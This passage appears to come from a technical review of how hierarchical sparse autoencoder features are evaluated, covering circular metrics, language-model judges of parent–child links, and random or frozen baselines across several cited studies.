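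H-SAE had near-random interpretability and near-zero abstractness. Chance would give an abstractness of 0.5, so its hierarchy was almost completely inverted by this measure. The examples suggest that the children's incoherence made them look broader than their parents, since incoherent features score as abstract. One parent was fairly coherent, covering kitchens and living rooms, while the images for one of its children had nothing obvious in common. A meaningless parent would likewise make nearly all its children look suitably specific.

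Abstractness was 0.94 when Grandien and colleagues replaced the features with the true categories of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. The score therefore works when every node is a real category, which is not the case in H-SAE.

For soft absorption, the average correlation was above zero for every SAE type, but each type had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation. Only the negative values are good evidence of absorption, because a perfect SAE would have a correlation near zero if the strengths of "city" and "Paris" varied independently. Even a negative value could have another cause, since Grandien and colleagues normalized the vectors before training. If this made the vectors similar in length, the parent would tend to be weaker when the child was stronger, even without absorption. Low dominance is even weaker evidence, since a child can contribute more than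 its parent without absorption.

No single score is enough to validate a hierarchy. On CLIP, the matching-pursuit SAE produced a hierarchy only when Grandien and colleagues linked its features by masked cosine similarity. That hierarchy's dominance of 0.94 and positive correlation of 0.34 look excellent, but its activation implication was only 0.12 and its abstractness only 0.03.

### When the test repeats the rule that made the links

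Grandien and colleagues made their hierarchies by linking features whose conditional activation was at least 0.9, except for H-SAE, whose links are built in. They then scored the links on activation implication, which is nearly the same quantity, so a high score is guaranteed unless the links fail to hold on new images. As they point out, this procedure controls for implication by design, which means the score can't be independent evidence for the hierarchy.

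The rule's weighted value differs from coverage only in that it weights each image by the child's activation. If a child has an activation of 9 on five images and 1 on five others, and the parent is active only on the first five, coverage is 0.5 but the weighted value is 0.9. The link passes even though the parent is inactive on half the images.

The selection rule also affects the other scores. It requires the parent to be active, which removes pairs with hard absorption before soft absorption is measured. The soft absorption result therefore describes only the remaining pairs, and doesn't show how many true pairs the rule discarded.

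Other hierarchies have the same problem with different measures:

| Method | Rule or training objective | Measure that partly repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree SAE | A child is active only if its parent is | Coverage |
| Tree SAE | The broad features must reconstruct the vector alone | Alignment with the child's probe |
| HSAE | A parent's contribution should equal the sum of its children's | Coverage and logical-OR distance |
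| AG-SAE | Parents must match the child, and the child must improve reconstruction | Prediction and non-redundancy |
| H-SAE | A narrow feature is active only if its broad feature is | Activation implication |

These measures are still useful for checking that a method does what its designers intended. They are misleading when a paper compares methods and only one was trained or selected for the measure. A score that none of the methods optimized is better for comparing them, which is one reason researchers use language models as judges.

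### Language models as judges of feature pairs

For links with one parent, Shen and colleagues adapted a question that Luo and colleagues had used with a language model, about whether one concept is a subset or a more specific version of the other. They gave their judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a label and three passages for each feature, but not the method that had produced the link. Unlike the earlier version, their question specified which feature was the supposed parent and which was the child, so a "yes" should also support the direction of the link. Swapping the two features and repeating the question would be an easy way to check this. If the answer were still "yes", the judge would be responding to relatedness, or to the words "parent" and "child" in the question.

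For links with several parents, the judge received only the labels. It had to reject the set if any parent was irrelevant or if the features merely tended to occur together. The rule is sensible, but the judgement depends entirely on labels that the same model wrote. If the model had mislabelled a feature for capitalized names as "city", it would later accept "Paris" as a child because it would have no evidence of the mistake. The judge also can't detect absorption, because a "city" feature that doesn't activate on "Paris" can have the same label and top-activating passages as one that does.

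A rate of "yes" answers means little without the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of true links. If it also accepts 30 percent of false ones, AG-SAE's rate of 77 percent implies that about 78 percent of its links are true. If it accepts 60 percent of false ones, the same rate implies that only about 57 percent are true. The false links used to measure the judge's errors would have to include hard cases, such as siblings and features that often occur together, because a hierarchy is likely to contain those mistakes.

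*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows how to report a check on an automatic classifier of single features. It gave a language model equal numbers of features that the classifier had passed and failed, without revealing which were which. It then reported how often the model agreed with the classifier on each group, along with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. A check on feature pairs should use links that people have judged, since two automatic methods can agree and both be wrong.

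Mismatched pairs are another control. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), one language model named features and another wrote passages to fit the names. When the passages came from a different feature's name, accuracy was 2 to 4 percent for SAE features but 36 to 66 percent for individual neurons and random directions, because these units are active on almost any text. A dense parent could likewise seem to fit any child, and pairing it with another parent's children would reveal this. *SAE-Audit* also used a harder test that included passages on which a feature was only weakly active. In tests of parent–child pairs, such passages would help expose links that depend on faint activations, like the one between "time" and party names.

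### Random baselines and frozen holdouts

An SAE can score well on standard tests even when much of it is random. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in the first, froze the encoder directions in the second, and kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value in the third. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding single features for labelled concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge.

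These baselines are partly learned. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned component that makes up 36 percent of its squared length, and the rest of the SAE trains normally. They are still a demanding control for hierarchies. One could train such an SAE, build its hierarchy by the usual method, and run the same tests on it. If it had almost as many convincing families as the ordinary SAE, the ordinary SAE's families would be poor evidence that training had recovered the model's own hierarchy.

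Shuffling the links of a finished hierarchy tests only whether the chosen pairs are better than other pairs from the same SAE, provided that the replacement parents are active about as often as the real ones. Grandien and colleagues found that the baseline also has to come from the same SAE. On CLIP, the average similarity between arbitrary features was about 0.6 for most SAE types but 0.85 for H-SAE. A sibling similarity of 0.85 would therefore be well above chance for a Top-K SAE but no better than chance for H-SAE.

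Holdouts also protect against choosing thresholds or examples because they happen to work on the data at hand. Shen and colleagues chose links on one part of their data and thresholds on another, then froze everything before the final tests. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues likewise froze their statistic before testing it on new word families against random siblings. New text can expose a link that rested on chance matches on a few tokens, but not one that rests on a dense feature or a frequent companion, because those associations are real and will recur in any similar text.
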